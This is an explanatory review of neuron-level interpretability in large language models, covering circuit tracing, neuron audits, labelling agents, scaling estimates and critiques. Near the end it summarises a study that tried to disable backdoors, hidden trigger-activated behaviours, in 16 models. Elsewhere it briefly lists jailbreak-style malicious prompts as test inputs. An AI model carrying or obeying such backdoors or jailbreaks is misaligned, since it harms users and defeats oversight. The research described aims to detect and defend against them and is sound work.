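A low score in 2023 did not prove that a neuron was unreadable, because GPT-4 might have written a bad explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that scores improved when a more capable model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 revised them after considering possible counterexamples. The method also covered only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences.

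### Gated neurons and their two poles

The neurons themselves have also changed. Many newer language models, including those in the studies below, use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, and multiply them after passing *g* through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first sum, g, acts as a gate. When g is 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u is 3 and about −11.8 if u is −3. When g is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about −0.2 if u is 3.

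A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it may respond to different things in each case. Researchers call the two signs its poles and often label them separately. Separate labels make a neuron look easier to interpret than a single label would, but they also double the number of possible labels. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole, though the two functions may differ.

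Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features while keeping activations sparse. If so, some of the improvement since 2023 comes from changes in the models rather than better tools.

### Circuits made of neurons

In an experiment presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP layer's output, the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that this put neurons at a disadvantage, because each number in the output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, the neuron circuits became about 100 times smaller.

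Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The team used four such sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 more to test it.

They measured the model's preference as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. A circuit's faithfulness is

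(preference with only the circuit intact − preference with every part averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with every part averaged)

If the full model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone has 3.6, and a model with every part averaged has 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. The team also averaged only the neurons in the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared without them.

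Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so the team first estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron at several points between two sentences, and its estimates can be noisy. The team's alternative, RelP, holds the gates, the attention pattern and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values for the current sentence. The output is then close to a simple sum, and a single calculation back through the network gives each neuron's share of it. The team ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in this approximation could lead to a worse choice of neurons but could not make a bad circuit look good.

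With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the preference nearly disappeared without them. That is a tiny fraction of the total, since the model has 458,752 neurons and the circuits count each one separately at every token. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons also avoid the error that autoencoders introduce by only approximating the model's activations. Nobody can interpret this error, and a circuit of autoencoder features has to either include it or ignore it.

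The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. The string-closing circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has only 9 connections. The tasks are different, but nobody could follow 100,000 connections by hand. The result also concerns only the size of circuits, and a short list of neurons is useful to a reader only if each neuron makes sense.

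To see whether they did, Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama trained for conversation to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top candidates for the next token. They then read automatic descriptions of these neurons, which an earlier project had selected from 20 candidates per neuron by testing how well each predicted the neuron's activations. From the 257, they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

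| Group | Example of a description |
|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. |
| State | Statehood |
| Dallas | Various locations in Texas |
| Texas | (no description given) |
| Say a capital | The word "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" |

The team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 to see whether the model's answer changed as expected. It did for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital but chose one from another state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. The neuron that responds to "is" had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. Changing its activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

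This is stronger evidence than a good label, because it shows that some neurons do what their labels suggest. But the team chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions, so we can't infer from them how readable the other 234 are. The descriptions can also be loose. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and "words ending in 'un'" has no obvious connection to Austin. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

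### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata looked at typical neurons instead of those in a particular circuit. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, he estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main thing, often with minor offshoots on related subjects. About 7% do two related things, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for mixtures of experts, including Kimi K3.

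These figures depend heavily on how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its activation is about 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. The verdict then depends on the threshold:

| Weakest activation that counts | What the neuron responds to | Likely verdict |
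|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Titanic | One job |
| 3 | The Titanic and other voyages | One job with an offshoot, or two related jobs |
| 1 | The Titanic, other voyages and steam engines | Two or three related jobs |

Cammarata says that a neuron's weak activations are mostly for things related to what activates it strongly, and that including them seldom turns a sensible neuron into a meaningless mixture. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

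Researchers can set the threshold as a fraction of a neuron's strongest activation, as in the table, or as a percentile. Percentiles are more common, but they can make a neuron that detects something rare look messy. If the Titanic comes up once in 100,000 tokens, the top 0.1% of the neuron's activations will include 99 other tokens for each one about the Titanic. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to every neuron and prefers to follow each neuron's own range of activations. This is reasonable for understanding individual neurons, but it makes an overall percentage harder to check, because a researcher who chooses a separate threshold for each neuron can make almost any of them look clean.

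Whether a neuron seems readable also depends on the tool used to study it. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The tool had used only the preceding text, so it missed what the neuron was predicting. Readability also depends on what researchers count as a single function. A neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could have one function or two.

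The rise from 1.7% to 90% combines several changes. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, came from automatic explanations of GPT-2's neurons, while the 90% figure is an expert's estimate for the separate poles of a much larger model's neurons and allows related offshoots. Cammarata calls the single score a rough guide and doesn't think its exact value matters much. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

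### Predicting a neuron's activations

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tried to replace such judgements with measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) examines neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It tests whether a neuron's strong activations account for most of its influence, whether the neuron has only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict when it will activate.

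For the first question, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 expert neuron activations in each layer on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. As described earlier, this raised the loss by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2, such an increase would typically lower the probability of the right token by about 6%, for example from 50% to 47%.

The test removes the weak activations together, so it would detect many small contributions that matter only in combination. But the model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the team left all of its neurons on. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, and keeping 12% was enough to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%.

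An average loss can also hide damage to rare behaviours. Suppose some weak activations matter on only 1 token in 10,000, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by just 0.0005, less than 1% of the increase in the example above. Weak activations that are unimportant for ordinary text may therefore still matter for an unusual behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by examining the circuits around it as well as the text that activates it. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Two very different passages can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode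 for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than comparing passages by eye, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. It also sets a different standard from the one that neurons failed to meet in 2023, under which the Colorado neuron would be polysemantic however rarely tornadoes activated it. The rare function hardly affects an estimate of what the neuron usually does, but someone who needs to rule out a dangerous behaviour can't ignore a function just because it is rare.

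The third question was how well people or other models could use a description of a neuron. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three main ways.

- *Detection.* A language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
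- *Simulation.* A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it is strong. The team then removed the neuron and put these predictions in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
- *Writing new text.* A language model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

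Random text makes detection fairly easy. A random passage is unlikely to mention any ship, so the description "ships" would do almost as well for the Titanic neuron as "the Titanic". Passages about other ships would be a harder test. A 95% success rate may also be too low for monitoring a neuron that rarely activates. If the neuron activates in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time both when it activates and when it doesn't, they will produce more than 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

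Simulation is more demanding, and it improves on the 2023 score because it counts errors only to the extent that they affect the model's predictions. But the 73% is a share of the increase in loss that could be reversed, which may be less than the total increase. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.0010 and at most 0.0008 of that could be reversed, a score of 73% would mean reversing about 0.0006. The test also covers only strong activations, so a description can score well without explaining what the neuron does the rest of the time.

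If text written to fit a neuron's description strongly activates the neuron, that is good evidence that the description captures at least one of its triggers, but it can't rule out others.

Tigges and colleagues consistently found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a description predicts it. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Starting with strong activations is therefore sensible, although 6% of a neuron's activations can still cover a lot of text. All of these measurements come from one model.

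### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated things may still do one simple job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that an MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the text affects only the size and sign of what it adds. In work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, they therefore looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add.

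To put this output into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words at some point in its processing. The lens measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, and averages these effects over many positions in many texts to produce a fixed translation from that layer's activations to words.

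The average can be misleading because it gives every position equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Their improved version groups similar activations, averages each group, and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", although judging by its inputs alone, it seems to combine computer security with the Bible.

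The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of its list of numbers. This raises the score of "John". In a simplified example, if the list would lower that score by 2 and the activation is −3, the neuron raises the score by −3 × −2 = 6. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would miss this effect.

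A full explanation of a neuron needs both its input and its output. "Adds John" describes this neuron's effect well, but it leaves out when the neuron will be active and doesn't distinguish between the two subjects. Someone who wanted to know whether the model was dealing with hacking could learn little from this neuron alone and would have to look at the neurons that activate it.

The John neuron is only one example, so Shone and Dunlap also checked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The invented neuron for A and B would do it every time, because it makes both tokens more likely whenever it is on. Such neurons seem to be uncommon in the models they studied, even if they are the best solution for a model with only one neuron. A larger model can use other neurons to tell A from B.

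The figure counts sampled cases, not neurons, and it depends on which concepts the J-lens can express in words. Gurnee and colleagues believe that much more automatic processing underlies the concepts a model can report. If a neuron contributes to that processing and also adds one nameable concept, the lens might show only the concept.

Shone and Dunlap's second finding is that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning mostly stayed the same. If a neuron in layer 10 adds the concept "Texas", for example, a researcher can probably interpret a similar output in layer 20 in the same way. Earlier studies had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate an early neuron to a late one. Stable meanings would make circuits easier to follow, although researchers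 would still have to find out which later neurons use an output.

The third finding, by Shone and Dunlap, is that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. The Texas circuit has a similar structure, with separate neurons for Texan places, states and capitals. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which had suggested that facts are spread out in a way nobody could read. Switching off one neuron may change nothing, even when its label is correct, because other paths still lead to the answer.

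In their second article, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons chosen from this information were useful in practice. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, possibly because harmful text is a broad category and a single neuron may cover only part of it. Neurons did better at steering a model's behaviour, where adding their fixed outputs to the model's activations worked about as well as methods that need training.

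## How much is there to read as models grow?

Good labels for single neurons make a large model easier to study, but a larger model has more neurons to label and more connections to trace. In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how quickly this work grows across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts.

### A smaller share but a larger number

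Tigges and colleagues set the weakest neurons of one model to zero, which raised its loss by 2.9%. Inneratom-ai built on this experiment and looked for the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number kept on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other three dense families, from Alibaba (Qwen3), the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and IBM (Granite), showed the same pattern of a falling share and a rising number:

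| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Total rise | Average rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 18% |

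The last column adjusts for some families covering a much wider range of sizes than others. Even with this adjustment, the number rises about three times as fast in Gemma 3 as in Granite, so no single growth rate fits all models.

Suppose the number of neurons kept is proportional to the total number raised to some power p. If p were 1, a model would always need the same share of its neurons, and if p were 0, it would always need the same number. For Gemma 3,

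p = ln 20.5 / ln 36 ≈ 0.84

so a model with twice as many neurons has to keep about 79% more of them. If this continued, a dense model with ten times as many neurons as the largest Gemma 3 would need about 2 million per token, or 15% of its total. This is a rough projection, because it uses only the two ends of one family.

In these results, explaining a larger model takes a smaller share of its neurons but a greater number of them. The share is more useful for deciding whether neurons are a sensible unit of study, since a model that needed nearly all of its neurons on every token would be hard to break into parts. To judge how much work an explanation takes, the number is the better measure, because reading 286,000 labels takes about 20 times as long as reading 14,000, however many other neurons can be ignored.

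Some neurons contribute nothing on any input, and these lower the share without reducing the amount there is to read. An earlier study, *Neurons in Large Language Models* by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, found that larger models had more of these dead neurons and more neurons that simply detect particular tokens. The token detectors should be among the easiest neurons to label.

The rising number of neurons may partly reflect a stricter test. A 2.9% increase in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2, so larger models, which usually have lower losses, are allowed a smaller increase. They also make better predictions, and some of the extra neurons probably support knowledge that the small models lack. The number might grow more slowly if the models were compared at equal loss.

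The numbers also measure how many neurons it takes to preserve a model's whole prediction. One behaviour can need far fewer, such as the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. But different tokens need different neurons, so understanding the whole model would require reading many more than 286,000.

Mixtures of experts followed a similar pattern in one comparison of two Granite models. The larger model needed more neurons per token, mostly because it had more layers. Extra layers also multiply the paths between neurons, which this measure does not count.

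### The neurons nobody has explained

Cammarata could not yet explain about 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. According to its published configuration, the model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. At two poles per neuron, that is 3,276,800 poles, of which about 66,000 to 131,000 are unexplained. Spending ten minutes on each of these would take one researcher between five and eleven years of full-time work.

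Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, where the same percentages would leave 10 to 20 million poles unexplained. If those percentages stay the same as models grow, the number of unexplained poles grows as fast as the total number of neurons, and therefore faster than the number of neurons needed on each token in Gemma 3.

These totals are only as reliable as the preliminary percentages used to calculate them. Some of the unexplained poles may also turn out to be simple once researchers have better tools, as the Titanic neuron's odd activations did.

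Even a small share of unexplained neurons can affect most explanations. If 2% of neurons were unexplained and they were spread evenly through the model, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain four of them on average, with only about a 1.8% chance of containing none. At 4%, this chance would fall to about 0.03%. But the unexplained neurons may be spread unevenly. They would rarely appear in circuits if they mostly had weak effects, and would appear more often if they were concentrated in the layers that do the hardest processing. Measuring how much the loss rises without them would help show how much they matter, and would be more informative than the percentage alone.

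### How much of a computation can researchers trace?

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the circuit that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, uses to pick the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their tools worked at this size and led them to a small set of important attention heads and MLP layers. However, their account of what some of the heads did was only partly right when they replaced the usual letters with random labels.

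Two years later, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation for a single prompt. The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the neurons of every MLP layer with a longer list of features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar neurons in successive layers, which shortens the circuits.

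For a given prompt, the graph has a node for each active feature and each token. An arrow between two features shows how much the first one adds to the second. The graph also has error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce and can't be traced further back. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why.

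The team tested the features on a small model with 18 layers. With 10 million features in place of its neurons and no error nodes, the model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement might have been higher on ordinary text.

Ameisen and colleagues then applied the method to a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features, three times as many as for the small model. An average of 235 features were active on each token, compared with 88 in the small model, and the error in reproducing the layers' outputs was 21.7%, up from 11.5%. Researchers had more to read for the larger model, and the features left out more of its computation. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and more features would reduce the error.

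A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer. This makes the graph readable but less complete. Completeness here means the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. In one example, where the model completes an acronym, it fell as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
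|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Someone who wants to go from 70% to 87% therefore has to read more than four times as many nodes.

Completeness also counts partial explanations. In another graph, before any pruning, completeness was 80%, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The other 39% began at error nodes. An explanation can therefore cover most of the inputs to each important node and still miss much of the chain of causes.

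*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is a rough judgement by the people who built the tool. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, the researchers found that the model plans rhymes before it writes a line of verse, but they saw features for the planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not have planned rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

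Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is that the mechanisms are complex, even for fairly simple prompts. Some of this complexity comes from routine features. When the model adds two numbers, for example, many active features represent only that the text is about mathematics or that the answer should be a number. These features are necessary for the right answer, but they do not explain how the model works out which number to give. A researcher can reasonably leave them out of an explanation of addition, but an account of the whole model would have to include them.

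The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced in 2026 have no error nodes. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much worse than transcoder features, both at reproducing the model's output and on measures of readability. They set weak neurons to zero throughout the model. Arora and colleagues instead looked for the neurons that mattered for one task and fixed the rest at their average, which is an easier standard to meet. Their method removes one obstacle to tracing large models, but it leaves far too many connections to follow by hand.

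### Can AI agents keep up?

People cannot label millions of neurons by hand, so AI systems would have to do it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that labels features through repeated experiments. It proposes a description of a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model under study. It then scores the description in seven ways and revises it to address the weakest scores.

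In one case, an ordinary automatic label described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that informal French mattered most. The label was based only on the strongest examples, so it reflected the subject of the texts but not their language.

With GPT-4o mini, a small language model, the agent cost $0.0061 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a label written in a single step. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of $0.124 with the more capable GPT-5.4. They measured these costs on sparse autoencoder features, but if neuron poles cost the same, labelling every pole would cost roughly this much:

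| Model | Poles | Single-step label | Agent with GPT-4o mini | Agent with GPT-5.4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 884,736 | $180 | $5,400 | $110,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,276,800 | $660 | $20,000 | $410,000 |
| Kimi K3 | about 506 million | $100,000 | $3.1 million | $63 million |

The last column may be too low. The same projection gives less than $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured cost. The figures also cover only the agent's language model, not the experiments it runs, which would cost far more on Kimi K3 than on the small models in the study. Still, neither cost nor time alone would stop a large AI company from labelling most of its models' neurons. The agent took about three minutes per feature, so a thousand copies could label all of Qwen3-32B in about a week.

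It is less clear that the extra testing produces better labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the agent's revised descriptions scored higher than the original for about 80% of features. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would score highest 80% of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, a revision scored highest only 64% of the time. Testing can correct a label, as it did for the French feature, but these win rates don't show that it usually does.

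The *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment on all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, a fairly large model. Researchers raised and then lowered each neuron's activation while asking the model "Who are you?", and another language model sorted the replies. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

This shows that experiments can now cover a whole model, but it is weak evidence of what most of the neurons normally do, because the pushes were often larger than the typical size of the entire residual stream and the library uses only one question. No person has checked the labels. At ten seconds each, reading the descriptions of every pole in Qwen3-32B would take more than 9,000 hours, so people would depend on AI systems to find the important descriptions as well as to write them.

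Explaining a circuit is harder to automate than labelling its parts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that tried to explain circuits researchers had already found and published. The agent ran an average of 14 experiments or other queries on each part, then grouped parts with similar functions. Across six tasks, its explanations matched the published ones about as often as explanations from a language model that saw one fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

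These circuits had between 8 and 64 parts, mostly attention heads, and the agent did not have to find them. Even at this size, Haklay and colleagues had trouble judging the agent's answers. Claude seemed to remember the published findings for at least one task, and could guess others from the prompts. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. The team therefore proposes testing whether parts with the same description can replace one another in the model, which requires no published answer.

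## Does reading the parts predict what a large model will do?

Someone could read a label for every neuron in a large model and still not know what the model would do next. In the smoke alarm network, both labels were correct, but the alarm stayed silent during a fire. Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding whole models. Researchers have since gathered some practical evidence by trying to use neurons to find things that a model's answers do not reveal.

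### Objections to Cammarata's essay

MIT Technology Review collected several reactions to the essay in October 2026, which Newsroom America summarised. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. He also thought the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

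People have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so Hilton's figure is a judgement. It could be right even if, as Cammarata claims, about 90% of neuron poles do one main thing. Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 parameters for every neuron, and a ten-word label leaves out nearly everything about how those parameters work together.

The "hunch" objection has weakened since Potts made it. At the time, the case for readable neurons in language models rested largely on Cammarata's preliminary audits. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published measurements of how well descriptions predict neurons' activations. These measurements make the case more than a hunch, at least for the one model studied, but they do not answer Potts's other point, that the hard problems remain.

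Cammarata conceded to the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, considers it highly speculative that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs. A reply to his post describes a more modest benefit, that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders.

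AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the broader objection that an explanation a person can keep in mind would have to be about a billion times shorter than an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will hold an account of a whole model in their head. It is less of a problem for explanations that answer one question at a time, just as an engineer can find the cause of a crash without memorising the program.

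### Inputs that nobody has tried

Interpretability appeals largely because it might warn developers about harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks which texts Goodfire used to reach its conclusions. A label based on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

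The post suggests testing explanations on five kinds of text:

- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt
- nonsense made of random words
- "glitch tokens", which are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and other texts that training gave special emphasis
- malicious prompts, including those that trick a model into ignoring its rules

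For the first kind, testingthewaters proposes a random process with a hidden state. For example, a light might usually be red when a hidden switch is up and usually green when it is down, and the switch occasionally flips. The model sees a list of colours and has to predict the next one. If the probabilities are chosen at random, the model cannot have memorised the answer, so it has to work out the state of the switch from the list. A researcher with a label for every neuron would have to identify which neurons track the switch, and labels such as "Titanic" or "Texas" would not help.

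The post also says that an explanation should, at minimum, tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. Finding that Texas neurons are active when the model reads a question about Dallas hardly meets that standard. Suppressing those neurons and seeing the model name another state's capital is more informative, because we can't tell from the prompt which parts of the model to change.

The post reports no results for these tests. Tigges and colleagues did use new text, and it activated neurons more strongly than anything in their corpus. But a language model had written that text to match the neurons' descriptions, so it was not unfamiliar in the way a glitch token is. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to predict errors on unfamiliar code, but that was in a small weight-sparse model.

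### One direction, four behaviours

To predict what a model will do from its parts, we also need to know how the parts' effects combine. Researchers often assume that each effect grows in proportion to the strength of its part, and that the effects add up. If one direction in the residual stream represents Monday, a larger amount of it should suggest Monday more strongly. Adding the direction for informal writing should then produce informal writing about Monday.

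Hewitt built a counterexample to each assumption. He trained one vector that, at four different strengths, steers the model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing a response with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards one task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

A few ordinary neurons could produce the first effect. Suppose a direction has strength s and two later neurons take it as input. The first neuron's activation is max(0, s), and it adds that amount to the score for answering in French. The second neuron's activation is max(0, s − 3), and it adds three times that to the score for German.

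| Strength | Score for French | Score for German |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |

Someone who tested this direction only at strengths 2 and 4 would label it "French", but that label would be wrong at strength 6. The second effect can occur if the German neuron's input is the sum of two directions. At a strength of 2, neither direction activates the neuron alone, but together they give it an activation of 1.

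Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation, so the label "adds John" predicts what a neuron does at every activation only if a stronger activation produces more of the same effect.

One could object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, since he trained them to behave this way. He replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders or averaged activations are no more natural, and that vectors trained like his steer models better. He invites critics to offer a definition of "natural" that excludes his examples. Neurons may fit such a definition, because the model's own training produced their outputs. His experiments don't show how often a neuron's effect changes in kind as its activation grows, and he accepts that some directions may behave as the usual assumption predicts.

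The *Neuron Persona Library* comes close to testing this, but it does not compare a neuron's effects at different strengths. It pushed each neuron at up to four strengths, moving to a weaker push only if the reply was incoherent, and kept one reply. The study did find that strong pushes have unstable effects. About a third of the replies changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer processed at the same time. The clearest results were more stable, with 536 of 580 clear personas coming back when rerun in three groupings of prompts.

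Hewitt advises researchers to expect a model to respond in complicated ways to any intervention, and to judge methods by how well they control and monitor models.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers.

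The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations could predict this to some extent. The correlations would probably disappear after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, the number of false matches grows with the number of neurons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a search through all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B would produce about 22,000 false matches for any label.

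The probe would still succeed after the correction, perhaps because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. For the same reason, an untrained neuron can respond reliably to one word, and an automatic labeller might call it a detector for that word. The paper cites studies that found seemingly interpretable autoencoder features in untrained transformers and many incompatible explanations of the same random network.

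Researchers can address this problem with little extra work by running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and measuring how much better it does on the trained one. If descriptions predicted activations 95% of the time in a trained model and 90% of the time in its random copy, most of that accuracy would have little to do with what the model had learned. The paper also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks and with randomly rotated activations, in which each new "neuron" is an arbitrary mixture of the old ones.

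Tigges and colleagues used a related control, comparing neurons with random directions in the same trained model. This can show whether neurons are simpler than arbitrary mixtures, but not whether the method would also find simple neurons in an untrained model. Two other studies tested their methods on cases that should have had no explanation or a different one. Drori gave his pruning program a nonsensical task, and inneratom-ai regrouped tokens without the router, but neither used an untrained network.

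Such controls can change a conclusion. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They steered the models along a direction built from questions that had earlier helped a probe detect such behaviour. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

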